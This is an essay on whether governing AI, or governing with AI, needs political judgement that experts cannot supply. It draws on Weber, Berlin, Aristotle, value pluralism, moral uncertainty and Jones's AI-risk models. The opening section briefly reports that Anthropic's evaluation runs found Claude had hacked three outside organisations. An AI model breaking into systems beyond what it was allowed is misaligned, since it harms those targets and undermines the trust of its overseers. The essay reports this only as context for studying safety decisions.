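# Whether governing AI, or governing with AI, needs political judgement that experts cannot supply

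## What political judgement is and what is claimed for it

Political judgement is the ability to decide well for a group in a particular situation, where values conflict and no rule fixes the answer. Philosophers have written about it since Aristotle, mostly with statesmen in mind. It matters to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because some people hold that the large decisions about the technology, such as how fast to develop it and what to let it decide, are political and that no expert analysis can settle them. Expert analysis here means estimating facts, risks and the consequences of options, whether trained specialists or AI systems do the work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an early statement of the view, arguing that conflicts over AI regulation in democracies will go beyond technical disagreement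 to disagreement about values.

### The waiting developer

Suppose a company has built a more capable AI system and must choose how long to wait before releasing it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, faced several similar choices in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. Only the first of these decisions is about release, but all three required weighing how long to wait.

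Specialists can tell such a company a good deal, including how often its models fail. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs (trials of a model on set tasks) and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. This count describes behaviour under test conditions. To work out the probable harm, someone must estimate how many people will use the system, what they will use it for and how well the safeguards will hold. These estimates are rougher, but making them is the same kind of work. Specialists can also say what a delay would achieve. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and it is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

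The downsides of waiting can be estimated too. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" in remarks quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The financial cost is harder to estimate. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, pointed out that an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced index funds to buy it. The share price is therefore poor evidence of whether waiting cost the company money. A longer wait may also hurt people outside the company by delaying the hoped-for benefits of AI, which in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier,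 Part 2*, include treatments for major diseases.

Suppose the specialists do their work perfectly and give the company a table with one row for each possible wait, showing the chance of a serious accident, the number of patients who will get a treatment later than they could have, and the share of the company's lead that will disappear. Someone still has to choose a row. They must decide how many late treatments to accept to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and whether harm to bystanders who never agreed to the risk should count for more than equal harm to paying customers. They must also decide whether a rival country getting there first is one harm to weigh among others or something to prevent almost regardless of the other harms.

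Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic set itself a wait of 14 days before using a new model to help build the next, but wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier developer. Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The difference between the two waits need not be arbitrary. A company that waits loses ground to its rivals unless they wait too, so a person with fixed aims could sensibly favour a short wait for one company alone and a longer one for all. The choice still seems to leave room for political judgement, because somebody has to decide how much lost ground is too much.

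### Technical and political questions

A technical question is one that evidence and method could settle among people who share aims. It may be very hard and may stay unsettled for decades. Whether a given safeguard will stop a determined attacker is a technical question even if nobody can answer it yet.

A political question is one that a group must answer with a single binding decision although its members disagree about aims or priorities. Disagreement alone does not make a question political. People disagree about how much risk to take on a mountain, for example, but each can decide whether to climb. When a powerful AI system is released, the date is the same for everyone, and bystanders cannot opt out of its effects on, say, the security of their bank or hospital.

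Many ordinary questions require both technical and political judgement. Deciding whether a model is safe enough, for example, means measuring its failure rate and choosing what rate to tolerate. The same is true of a proposal by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit how far AI systems should surpass people in intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Engineers can compute perplexity, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that how much smarter than people AI should become is something that "society will have to decide".

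### Weber on what science can settle

The classic argument that specialists reach a limit here comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) asked what science can offer a person who cares about facts only as a guide to action. He thought it could offer quite a lot, namely techniques for controlling things, training in how to think, and clarity about what taking a certain stand involves. Experience shows which means you will need, and you may find them so objectionable that you have to choose between them and the end. Experience also shows which side effects you must accept. And a practical position follows consistently from some ultimate outlooks and not from others, so a good teacher can make a student see what he has committed himself to.

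Weber observed that engineers and other technicians also have to choose the lesser evil, but that someone else usually gives them the end to pursue, which is not the case with "ultimate" problems. He used medicine as his example. Doctors presuppose that preserving life and reducing suffering are worthwhile, and they will keep a dying patient alive even if the patient begs them to stop. Medical science does not address the question of when life is worth living.

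Amodei's essay shows how this works in the case of the waiting developer. He gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. His belief about safety is an estimate of fact, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The other two reasons express ends, but they also depend on facts. For example, someone has to estimate whether a pause would let an authoritarian state get ahead. An adviser of Weber's kind could test all these estimates and ask which ranking of ends makes "slow down, but do not stop" a consistent position, but she could not supply the ranking herself.

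Weber makes the modest claim that facts about means and consequences are not enough to determine which end to choose, which already sets a limit to science. He also makes the more ambitious claim that the ultimate attitudes to life are irreconcilable, so no argument could settle the conflict between them. He mostly asserts this second claim, calling it a fundamental fact. One can accept the modest claim and still think that philosophers make progress on which ends to choose.

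Neither form shows how many real disputes are about ends. People who disagree about a release date may want the same things but estimate the odds differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-informed critic, considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". But much of the complaint in his *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is that Amodei assumes, without argument, that competent operation and moderate caution will reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a good part of that disagreement is factual.

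### Berlin and Aristotle on practical judgement

Weber also told his students that the qualities of an excellent scholar are not those of a political leader, and that a teacher has both only by accident. Isaiah Berlin, the British political theorist, tried to describe the leader's qualities in *Political Judgement*, a 1957 BBC radio talk that the *New York Review of Books* later printed as an essay.

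Berlin (1996) begins from the complaint that some statesman was "blind" to his times, and asks what there was to see. He did not believe the answer was a set of scientific laws of society that a ruler could learn. The proposed laws tended to be truisms, such as that reaction follows most revolutions, or else events overturned them. *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history* (Hörcher, 2026) treats this denial of general laws in politics as a key part of Berlin's thought. Berlin also had a practical objection. If a statesman in a crisis asked a team of political scientists to collect similar cases from history and extract what they have in common, the team would not find many cases, and once it had removed everything peculiar to each, too little would remain to help him.

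A statesman needs to grasp the particular situation he is in. Berlin compares him to a driver in desperate haste who comes to a rickety bridge. Some knowledge of engineering would be useful, but the driver has no time to survey and calculate, so the knowledge must already have become a half-instinctive skill. In politics, the skill is to integrate a mass of overlapping information, which is too plentiful and changes too fast to label item by item, and to see it in terms of what you and others can do about it. Berlin likens this to the way conductors know their orchestras. He thought Bismarck had this skill and the Emperor Joseph II of Austria lacked it, although Joseph was probably better read.

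Berlin wrote that science should illuminate whatever it can. He told a story about Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, who was asked on what principle he decided whether to go to war and is said to have replied that he decided about an umbrella by looking at the sky. Berlin commented that this perhaps goes too far, and that if reliable political weather-forecasting existed, looking at the sky would count as too subjective. He thought such a science "very far to seek" but did not claim to have shown it impossible. Unlike Weber's, then, his case against experts in politics depends on the state of knowledge.

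The waiting developer needs something like this skill, because a table of risks cannot show whether rivals will respond to a public delay by slowing down or by overtaking. Amodei and Mowshowitz both judge how companies will react from their experience of people and incentives. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice merely to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other company about how much it matters.

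Berlin's account is weakest on how to tell who has good political judgement. He picks his examples in hindsight, from men who succeeded. He admits that luck plays a part, and adds that men of good judgement seem to have more of it. A sceptic would say that we call the lucky ones wise. *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment* raises a related worry about circularity, since we explain good judgement by character, and good character is just as hard to pin down.

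The idea of political judgement goes back to Aristotle's practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek). Book VI of his *Nicomachean Ethics* separates it from science and from art. Science demonstrates truths about what cannot be otherwise, whereas practical wisdom involves deliberation, and nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise. Art, in the sense of a craft, aims at a product beyond the activity, while good action is its own end. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom is a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which is why, Aristotle says, young people can become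 good mathematicians but do not seem to have practical wisdom. He calls political wisdom the same state of mind as practical wisdom, and names Pericles, the Athenian leader, as a man who had it.

Berlin and Aristotle disagree about whether political judgement requires virtue. Berlin says that successful statesmen have their special understanding "whether they are wicked or virtuous". For Aristotle, practical wisdom is a virtue, and a clever man who finds an efficient way to a bad end has not deliberated well. On Berlin's account, a person with political judgement may only be very good at getting what she wants. If Aristotle is right, she sees which end to pursue, and so can answer the question that Weber thought science must leave open.

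### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that decisions about AI need political judgement, they may be making any of three claims.

- The value claim: these decisions turn on conflicts of value that expert analysis cannot resolve.
- The skill claim: deciding well in politics takes a practical ability that cannot be reduced to theory or data.
- The authority claim: knowing the best answer does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

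Weber's argument supports the value claim, and Berlin's supports the skill claim. The authority claim is about legitimacy, which gives someone the right to make decisions that bind others, and it needs a separate argument. Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false, as a few changes to the example will show.

Suppose a country's citizens disagree deeply about how to weigh early cures against the risk of an accident, and no study can settle the disagreement. Once somebody fixes the weights, however, a simple program can work out the best release date, and no flair is needed. If anyone who did know the right weights, perhaps through moral insight, would also be entitled to impose them, then only the value claim is true in this country.

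In the next case, everyone agrees that the aim is to have as few deaths as possible over the next twenty years. The best date depends on how rival firms, ministers and the company's own engineers will react to a delay announced this particular week. No model predicts that, but a few experienced people can sense it. If reading the situation better than others is enough to give them the right to decide, as people sometimes say of a captain in a storm, then the skill claim is true and the other two are false.

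In the final case, everyone still shares the aim, and a reliable model gives the correct date, twelve weeks from now, so there is no conflict of values left and no need for flair. The company runs the model and announces that it will act on the answer whatever anyone says. Many people would still object that the company has no right to decide alone what risks everyone else will run, much as a surgeon who knows the best operation may not perform it on a patient who refuses. If they are right, the authority claim holds on its own.

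Public arguments often conflate these claims. Altman calls the proper limit on machine intelligence "a very deep question", which supports the value claim, and says that society will have to decide it, which belongs with the authority claim. The second claim does not follow from the first without a further premise, because if analysis cannot show which limit is right, it cannot show that a parliament's or a chief executive's choice is right either. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what satisfied means. That objection would stand even if six weeks were the right length. The post also complains that nobody outside the company can check whether the delay took place. This is a separate objection, because the company would still choose the dates even if an auditor could confirm them all.

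### Governing the arrival of AI and governing with AI

The waiting developer is an example of governing the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over much of the work and deciding that people now do. Here people decide on AI's pace and limits, and on which tasks to hand over to it. People govern with AI when they use the systems as advisers or let them decide. The developer could ask a model to estimate the risks of release or recommend a date, or could let the model set the date. A ministry could do the same for decisions unrelated to AI, such as those on housing or taxes.

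The value claim applies to both governing AI and governing with AI. A better forecasting system improves the table of risks but doesn't determine which row to pick. Governing with AI adds a further difficulty, because a system that recommends a single date has already weighted the outcomes, and the officials who read the recommendation may not notice that anyone chose that weighting.

The skill claim raises a different doubt in each case. For the transition, it is unclear whether anybody has the skill. Aristotle tied practical wisdom to long experience, and nobody has long experience of governing AI systems that may soon outdo people at most work. Even a minister who knows her parliament thoroughly may be a beginner here. For governing with AI, it is unclear whether a machine could acquire the skill, and Berlin's concession about political weather-forecasting leaves that possibility open.

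The authority claim is that greater knowledge alone does not give anyone the right to decide for others. It applies to the AI transition because a few companies and governments are setting terms that everyone will live under. It applies more strongly to governing with AI, because people usually justify handing a decision to a system by pointing to its greater knowledge.

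## Conflicts of value that analysis may not settle

Weber asserted that people's ultimate attitudes to life are irreconcilable, but he hardly argued for it. Berlin (1969) argued for something close to this in his 1958 essay *Two Concepts of Liberty*. The essay opens with the thought that if everyone agreed about the ends of life, only questions about means would remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those as they settle disputes between engineers or doctors. Berlin did not expect such agreement. He thought that even wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas could not reach certain answers about ends.

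### Berlin's value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. Berlin reached it by attacking the old belief that all genuine goods must fit together in a final harmony. He argued that we have no advance guarantee of this harmony, so we have to go by ordinary experience, in which people must often choose between equally ultimate ends. For example, justice can conflict with generosity, and public loyalties with private ones.

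Berlin insisted that people who trade one value for another lose something, even when they are right to make the trade. Someone who gives up some of his freedom to reduce other people's misery does not become freer in some higher sense. Similarly, a government may be right to hold back a medical AI system until inspectors have finished checking it, but if patients die in the meantime, the added safety of everyone else does not make up for their loss.

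Isaiah Berlin made three claims that one can accept separately: that there are many basic values, that people cannot realise all of them in full, and that some of them have no common measure. Only the third threatens expert analysis. If we could grade all values on one scale, he wrote, we could in principle make our moral decisions with a slide rule. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, reads him as saying that there are no correct weights for liberty, equality or mercy, however much we learn. If he is right, the paper argues, no consistent utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a single number) can represent human values completely.

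To show that some conflicts of value have no best answer, a pluralist needs more than the fact that values conflict. A household cannot spend the same money on both rent and food, but there may still be a best way to divide it. Berlin himself says that we compel children to go to school because we think ignorance is worse than the restraint. People make this comparison between knowledge and freedom without any scale for measuring them.

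### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument involves making one of two options slightly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would not seem better than the musical one either.

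The same reasoning applies to AI policy. A minister might have to choose between two policies, Fast and Slow. Under Fast, companies may release new AI systems as soon as they pass basic tests. Under Slow, outside inspectors spend months on every system before release. Serious accidents are less likely under Slow, but new medicines arrive later and incomes grow less. The minister has the specialists' best estimates of all these effects. She wants to know which policy is better for the country overall, and she reasons as follows.

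1. Fast is neither better nor worse than Slow.
2. Fast-plus is the same as Fast except that every household gets slightly more money, at no extra risk. Fast-plus is better than Fast.
3. Fast-plus is not better than Slow.
4. If Fast and Slow were equally good, anything better than Fast would also be better than Slow. Fast-plus would then be better than Slow, which contradicts step 3. So Fast and Slow are not equally good.
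5. Fast is therefore neither better than Slow, nor worse, nor equally good.

Step 4 is a matter of logic, and hardly anyone will dispute step 2, so the argument depends on the judgements in steps 1 and 3. A reader can test these by asking whether a small bonus to one policy would end the minister's difficulty. If the policies were tied, it should, because any bonus would make that policy the better one. If she finds the choice as hard as before, she never regarded the policies as tied. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang, who named the argument, cites empirical work suggesting that people do judge this way. She adds that it is reasonable to flip a coin between equally good options but not between options like these.

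### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

Philosophers use the terms of this debate in conflicting ways. Here, two values are incommensurable if they cannot be measured on one common scale, and two options are incomparable if no positive statement about how they compare is true, not even that they are equal. Chang stresses that incommensurability does not imply incomparability. There is no common unit for what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a life, but the achievement clearly contributes more.

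Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), names two further conditions that must hold before incommensurable values make a choice hard. Neither value can be definitely more important than the other, and each option must be significantly better on one of the values. Someone can rank a society with basic liberties and sufficient wealth above a richer society without those liberties, although no scale measures both goods. Similarly, delaying an AI system by a week to repair a flaw that would let attackers shut down hospitals is an easy choice, even if nobody can convert safety into income. An AI decision is therefore not necessarily hard just because the values at stake have no common unit.

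Boot's main example of a hard case is a health budget that can pay to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half the patients have a serious form of a disease and would each gain one year of life in full health, or its equivalent. The others have a milder form and would each gain two. The first group needs treatment more, but the second would benefit more from it. Boot argues that in cases like this nobody can assign determinate weights to need and benefit, so nobody can give a complete and impartial justification for either choice.

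Chang is more hopeful. She proposes that such options are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". When one option is better than another, the difference has a size and favours one side. When they are equal, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is not zero but favours neither.

Chang uses a chain of small steps to argue that such options are comparable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with Mozart and Michelangelo. In the minister's case, the chain starts from Fast and makes the policy slightly worse at each step, until Slow clearly beats it and the two are therefore comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny change of a single kind could make comparable options incomparable, and so concludes that Slow must be comparable with every policy in the chain,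 including the original Fast. Some critics reject this reasoning because it resembles the ancient puzzle in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

If options are on a par, Chang thinks, a person can still choose rationally by committing to one. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a reason she did not have before. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends this idea from one chooser to many stakeholders with different interests and power, and concludes that weighing the options becomes "inherently political". The idea is harder to apply to a country, because a person who commits to philosophy mostly binds herself, whereas a minister who commits a country to Fast also binds citizens who would have committed to Slow. Chang's account therefore cannot help a group until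 its members accept some way of committing together.

Groups may also find it harder to stick to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who moves from a musical career to a slightly worse legal one, and then to a slightly worse musical one. Each move seems permissible because the new career is on a par with the one she leaves, but she ends up worse off than she began. Governments that alternate in office could leave a country worse off in the same way, if one adopts Fast, the next an underfunded version of Slow, and the third a hastier version of Fast. The philosopher John Broome replies that a person who switches like this is not irrational if she disowns her earlier choice. New governments regularly disown what the last one did, but the country still ends up worse off.

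### Reasonable disagreement without pluralism

Philosophers have not settled whether any options are incomparable or on a par. But one can defend the value claim without settling this, by asking why people disagree about values.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls listed reasons why reasonable people disagree, which he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence on a question may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague and subject to hard cases. A person's whole experience of life affects how she assesses evidence and weighs values. Both sides of a question often have different kinds of moral considerations in their favour. Finally, no set of institutions has room for every value people might realise, so a society has to choose among them.

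These burdens could easily divide people over Fast and Slow. A father whose child has an untreatable disease and an engineer who once saw a safety system fail may study the same estimates and prefer different policies, without either being ignorant, selfish or bad at reasoning. Rawls expected such differences to last. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he described a plurality of conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines as "the normal result" of free institutions.

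Someone can accept all this and still reject Berlin's pluralism. According to *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism*, the philosopher Charles Larmore sees this as a strength of the burdens, because they do not rely on controversial ideas such as scepticism or value pluralism. A utilitarian who thinks happiness is the only basic value can believe that Fast is the right choice and still accept that reasonable people will go on preferring Slow. Even the last burden on Rawls's list, which sounds most like Berlin, implies only that a society must select among values, and one selection could still be the best.

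The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explained in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) why such disagreement calls for politics. The members of a group need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Waldron called these conditions the circumstances of politics, and they are much the same ones that make a question political. His argument holds even if one of the possible courses is right, because people still need a way to decide while they disagree about which it is.

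This defence is limited because the burdens of judgement affect questions of fact as well as questions of value, so a long-running dispute about AI may turn out to be about evidence. Disagreement among reasonable people also supports only the claim that analysis will not bring them to agree, not the stronger claim that it could never find the answer.

### More knowledge and more reflection

A critic of pluralism can say that Fast is either better or worse than Slow, and that the minister cannot tell which because she does not know enough. Her feeling that neither is better would then be a sign of ignorance, and further thought might remove it.

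Chang answers with cases in which there is nothing left to find out. Someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after adding whipped cream to the pie. She is the authority on this and cannot be badly wrong, because what matters is how they taste to her. The same goes for judging whether a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headache hurts more. Chang argues that once we accept these cases, we can expect others to have the same structure. Where people lack this authority, they can still be practically certain, meaning confident enough to act given what is at stake.

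Chang's answer is least convincing for choices like the minister's. Nobody knows what is good for a country the way a diner knows what tastes good to her, and Chang herself says practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher. A minister deciding about a possible catastrophe can rarely rule out that she has overlooked something.

Broome argues instead that the word "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that Fast is better than Slow. Chang has conceded that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule this out. Broome's own case against incommensurability depends on a principle to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples. But even if "better" is vague in the minister's case, more research on Fast and Slow will not settle her question, just as counting a borderline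 man's hairs more carefully does not settle whether he is bald.

Some conflicts of value do seem to have ended after enough argument. Berlin mentions that we forbid public executions and make children go to school. Both were once controversial, but few people in Britain would now reopen either question. This partly supports the critic's belief in reflection. But such changes can take generations, and a government may have only months to decide on a new AI system. If the critic is right, the minister has a reason to prefer whichever policy leaves later generations more room to correct her mistake. That policy need not be Slow, since people who die waiting for a treatment cannot benefit from a later correction.

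### Weighing moral theories by credence

Another reply accepts that the minister may never know which values are right, but denies that this leaves her without a method. People regularly act when they are unsure of the facts, by weighing each possibility by its probability. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, three philosophers, extended this approach to values in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The minister first asks how confident she is in each moral theory. Her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, is her credence in that theory. Where the theories allow it, she then gives each option a score for how choiceworthy it is on each theory, multiplies the score by her credence, and adds up the results:

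expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × the option's score on that theory)

Suppose she takes two theories seriously. Under the first, she should produce the greatest total benefit, and under the second, she should above all avoid imposing risks on people who have not agreed to them. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Greatest total benefit | No imposed risks |
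|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Slow | 6 | 8 |

If her credence is 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second, Fast scores 6 and Slow scores 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8. She should choose Slow, although she thinks the theory that favours Fast is more likely to be true. Fast scores higher only if her credence in the first theory is above two-thirds.

The weak point is the scale, because nothing in the second theory requires the scores 0 and 8. If she uses 0 and 4 instead, the theory still ranks the policies in the same order, but Slow now scores only 5.2 and Fast scores higher. The threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. To compare the theories, she has to know how bad an imposed risk is under one theory compared with lost benefits under the other, which is much the same problem that Berlin raised about values.

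To address this difficulty, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose adjusting the scores of theories that share no scale so that the spread is the same for each theory. For theories that only rank the options, they propose a points system borrowed from voting, which brings in some of the paradoxes of voting. These proposals are reasonable, but each involves a decision about how much influence a theory should have. The method is also designed for one person's credences. A country has millions of people with different credences, and anyone who averages them assumes that everyone's moral views should count equally, which is a political principle, though one many people would accept.

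Still, the reply weakens the value claim. The method lets a parliament replace a vague clash between benefit and consent with a more precise question, such as whether its members are more than two-thirds confident that total benefit is what matters. And if one policy ranks first under every plausible set of credences and scales, people can choose it without first resolving their disagreement about values.

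An AI adviser could run these calculations quickly, but officials would need to know when the result depends on the scale. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Such an adviser might recommend Fast without warning the minister that an equally defensible scale would have favoured Slow.

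### Shared public values

The last reply is that societies agree on more than the value claim suggests. John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, argues that people should base AI policy on what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values, the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 American citizens, over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality, and physical safety and security, among other values. Over 80% supported privacy, economic opportunity, access to health care and the protection of minority interests. Nelson thinks such values change slowly, whereas opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it.

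People who share some values can make a decision together without agreeing on a complete ranking of values. Nelson's example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, in which a polarised US Congress banned sharing explicit images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

But people can endorse the same list and still disagree about what to do when two items on it conflict. The father and the engineer could both tick health care and physical safety in Bozeman's survey and then vote for different policies. Nelson concedes that a society may have to give up some equality to pursue liberty, and that general support for fairness breaks down when people have to apply it, as in debates over affirmative action.

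His own policy ideas raise the same difficulty. He suggests requiring conspicuous labels on all deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or sound) that depict real people or matters of public significance, with criminal penalties for anyone who spreads unlabelled ones. He lists public safety and democratic governance as the relevant values. But the threat of prosecution may deter satirists, which affects freedom of speech, one of the values with over 90% support. A legislator still has to decide how much deterrence of satire to accept.

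Nelson does not expect experts to resolve such conflicts by consulting the list, because he thinks they cannot work out in advance what goals citizens will have. He writes that agreement comes from negotiation, persuasion and deliberation, and he recommends giving citizens time to learn about a technology and discuss it with one another. His evidence suggests that fewer AI decisions involve deep conflicts than one might think, but he leaves the rest to politics.

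### The version of the value claim that survives

The strongest version of the value claim is that some AI decisions have no correct balance of values. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. The small-improvement argument is most convincing in low-stakes cases, such as choices about desserts or headaches. As the stakes rise, it becomes harder to rule out that the chooser has missed something.

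A weaker version survives the replies. Specialists can discard every policy that loses under every plausible weighting of the values. For some AI decisions, more than one policy will remain, each significantly better on something important. Informed people arguing in good faith will then disagree about which to choose, and further analysis will not settle the disagreement before they have to act. This version does not depend on Berlin being right about the nature of value. Only a close look at a particular dispute can show whether the people in it disagree about values or about facts.

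## Two models of how much AI risk to accept

The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each built a mathematical model of how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in exchange for the possible benefits of advanced AI. When someone recommends a level of risk in words, it can be hard to tell which parts of the advice rest on evidence and which on values. A mathematical model makes this easier because its author has to write down every assumption, and readers can change one at a time and see how the advice changes.

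### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but might kill everyone. A planner who wants to maximize expected wellbeing chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. The best T depends on three quantities.

- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person while the AI runs.
- δ is the yearly chance that the AI ends human life.
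- γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The higher γ is, the less a comfortable person gains from doubling her income.

Let c be consumption per person, c₀ its level today, and u(c) the wellbeing it brings, with death counting as zero. Then

expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives. Suppose the planner considers one more year. There is a chance δ that everyone loses u(c). In return, consumption grows by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. She should continue as long as

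δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. When γ is 1 or more, this value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. The planner should stop the AI when this value reaches g/δ.

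### Same facts, different answers

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the long-run American growth rate. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ. In the table, today's consumption counts as 1.

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stop | Years of running | Total extinction risk |
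|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, the natural logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and humanity's chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, the planner solves 7c − 1 = 10 and stops once people are 57% richer. The acceptable risk ranges from 2% to 33% even though these planners agree on everything a specialist could tell them about the AI, because they disagree about how much people would benefit from becoming richer.

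Now suppose δ is 2%. Then g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so all three planners refuse to run the AI. They would also refuse at any other δ above 1.67% (10% divided by 6), so anyone who learned that the yearly danger was that high could stop arguing about γ. Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and experts' estimates of AI risk vary widely.

In this model, safety research widens the disagreement between the planners. If δ falls to 0.5%, the planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%, while the planner with γ = 3 stops within six years and accepts a total risk of 3%. People have more reason to use a safer AI, but how much more depends on what they think the extra wealth is worth.

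### How far γ is a fact

Economists estimate γ from people's behaviour, such as how they save and respond to risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values from 0.7 to 2 in a related model and prefer values above 1, which most estimates for individuals support. This is evidence against assuming a planner with γ = 1.

But the evidence comes from choices between ordinary levels of wealth. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only one-sixth better than the average American's life now. No data can test this directly, because nobody has lived with such wealth. Someone who thinks great wealth could buy new kinds of experience and achievement will find this limit too low, and that disagreement is partly about what makes a life good.

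A planner who knew exactly how individuals treat their own risks would still not know how to treat a risk to everyone. In Jones's model, the death of a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and that their view could justify more caution. One possible reason for their view, given by Growiec and Prettner, is that a population can make up for individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction.

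Jones also judges γ partly by what it implies. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for immediate infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing", and notes that much of the economic literature uses a higher γ anyway. Rejecting an assumption because of what it would permit is sensible, but it relies on moral reasoning rather than measurement.

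People who accept the same facts and the same γ can still disagree because they have different amounts to lose. With δ = 1% and γ = 2 again, a year of life is worth 13 to someone with twice the average American consumption, so she wants to stop at once. For someone with half the average it is worth 2.5, and he wants to run the AI for more than 11 years. Jones also concludes that poor people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. This assumes that the AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, which is far from guaranteed.

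### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model adds medicine. The planner now faces a one-time risk of extinction when she adopts the AI, and must decide the highest risk she would accept. If the AI's only effect is to raise growth to 10%, that limit is 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. They are higher because extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra consumption does, and are in the same units as the lives at risk.

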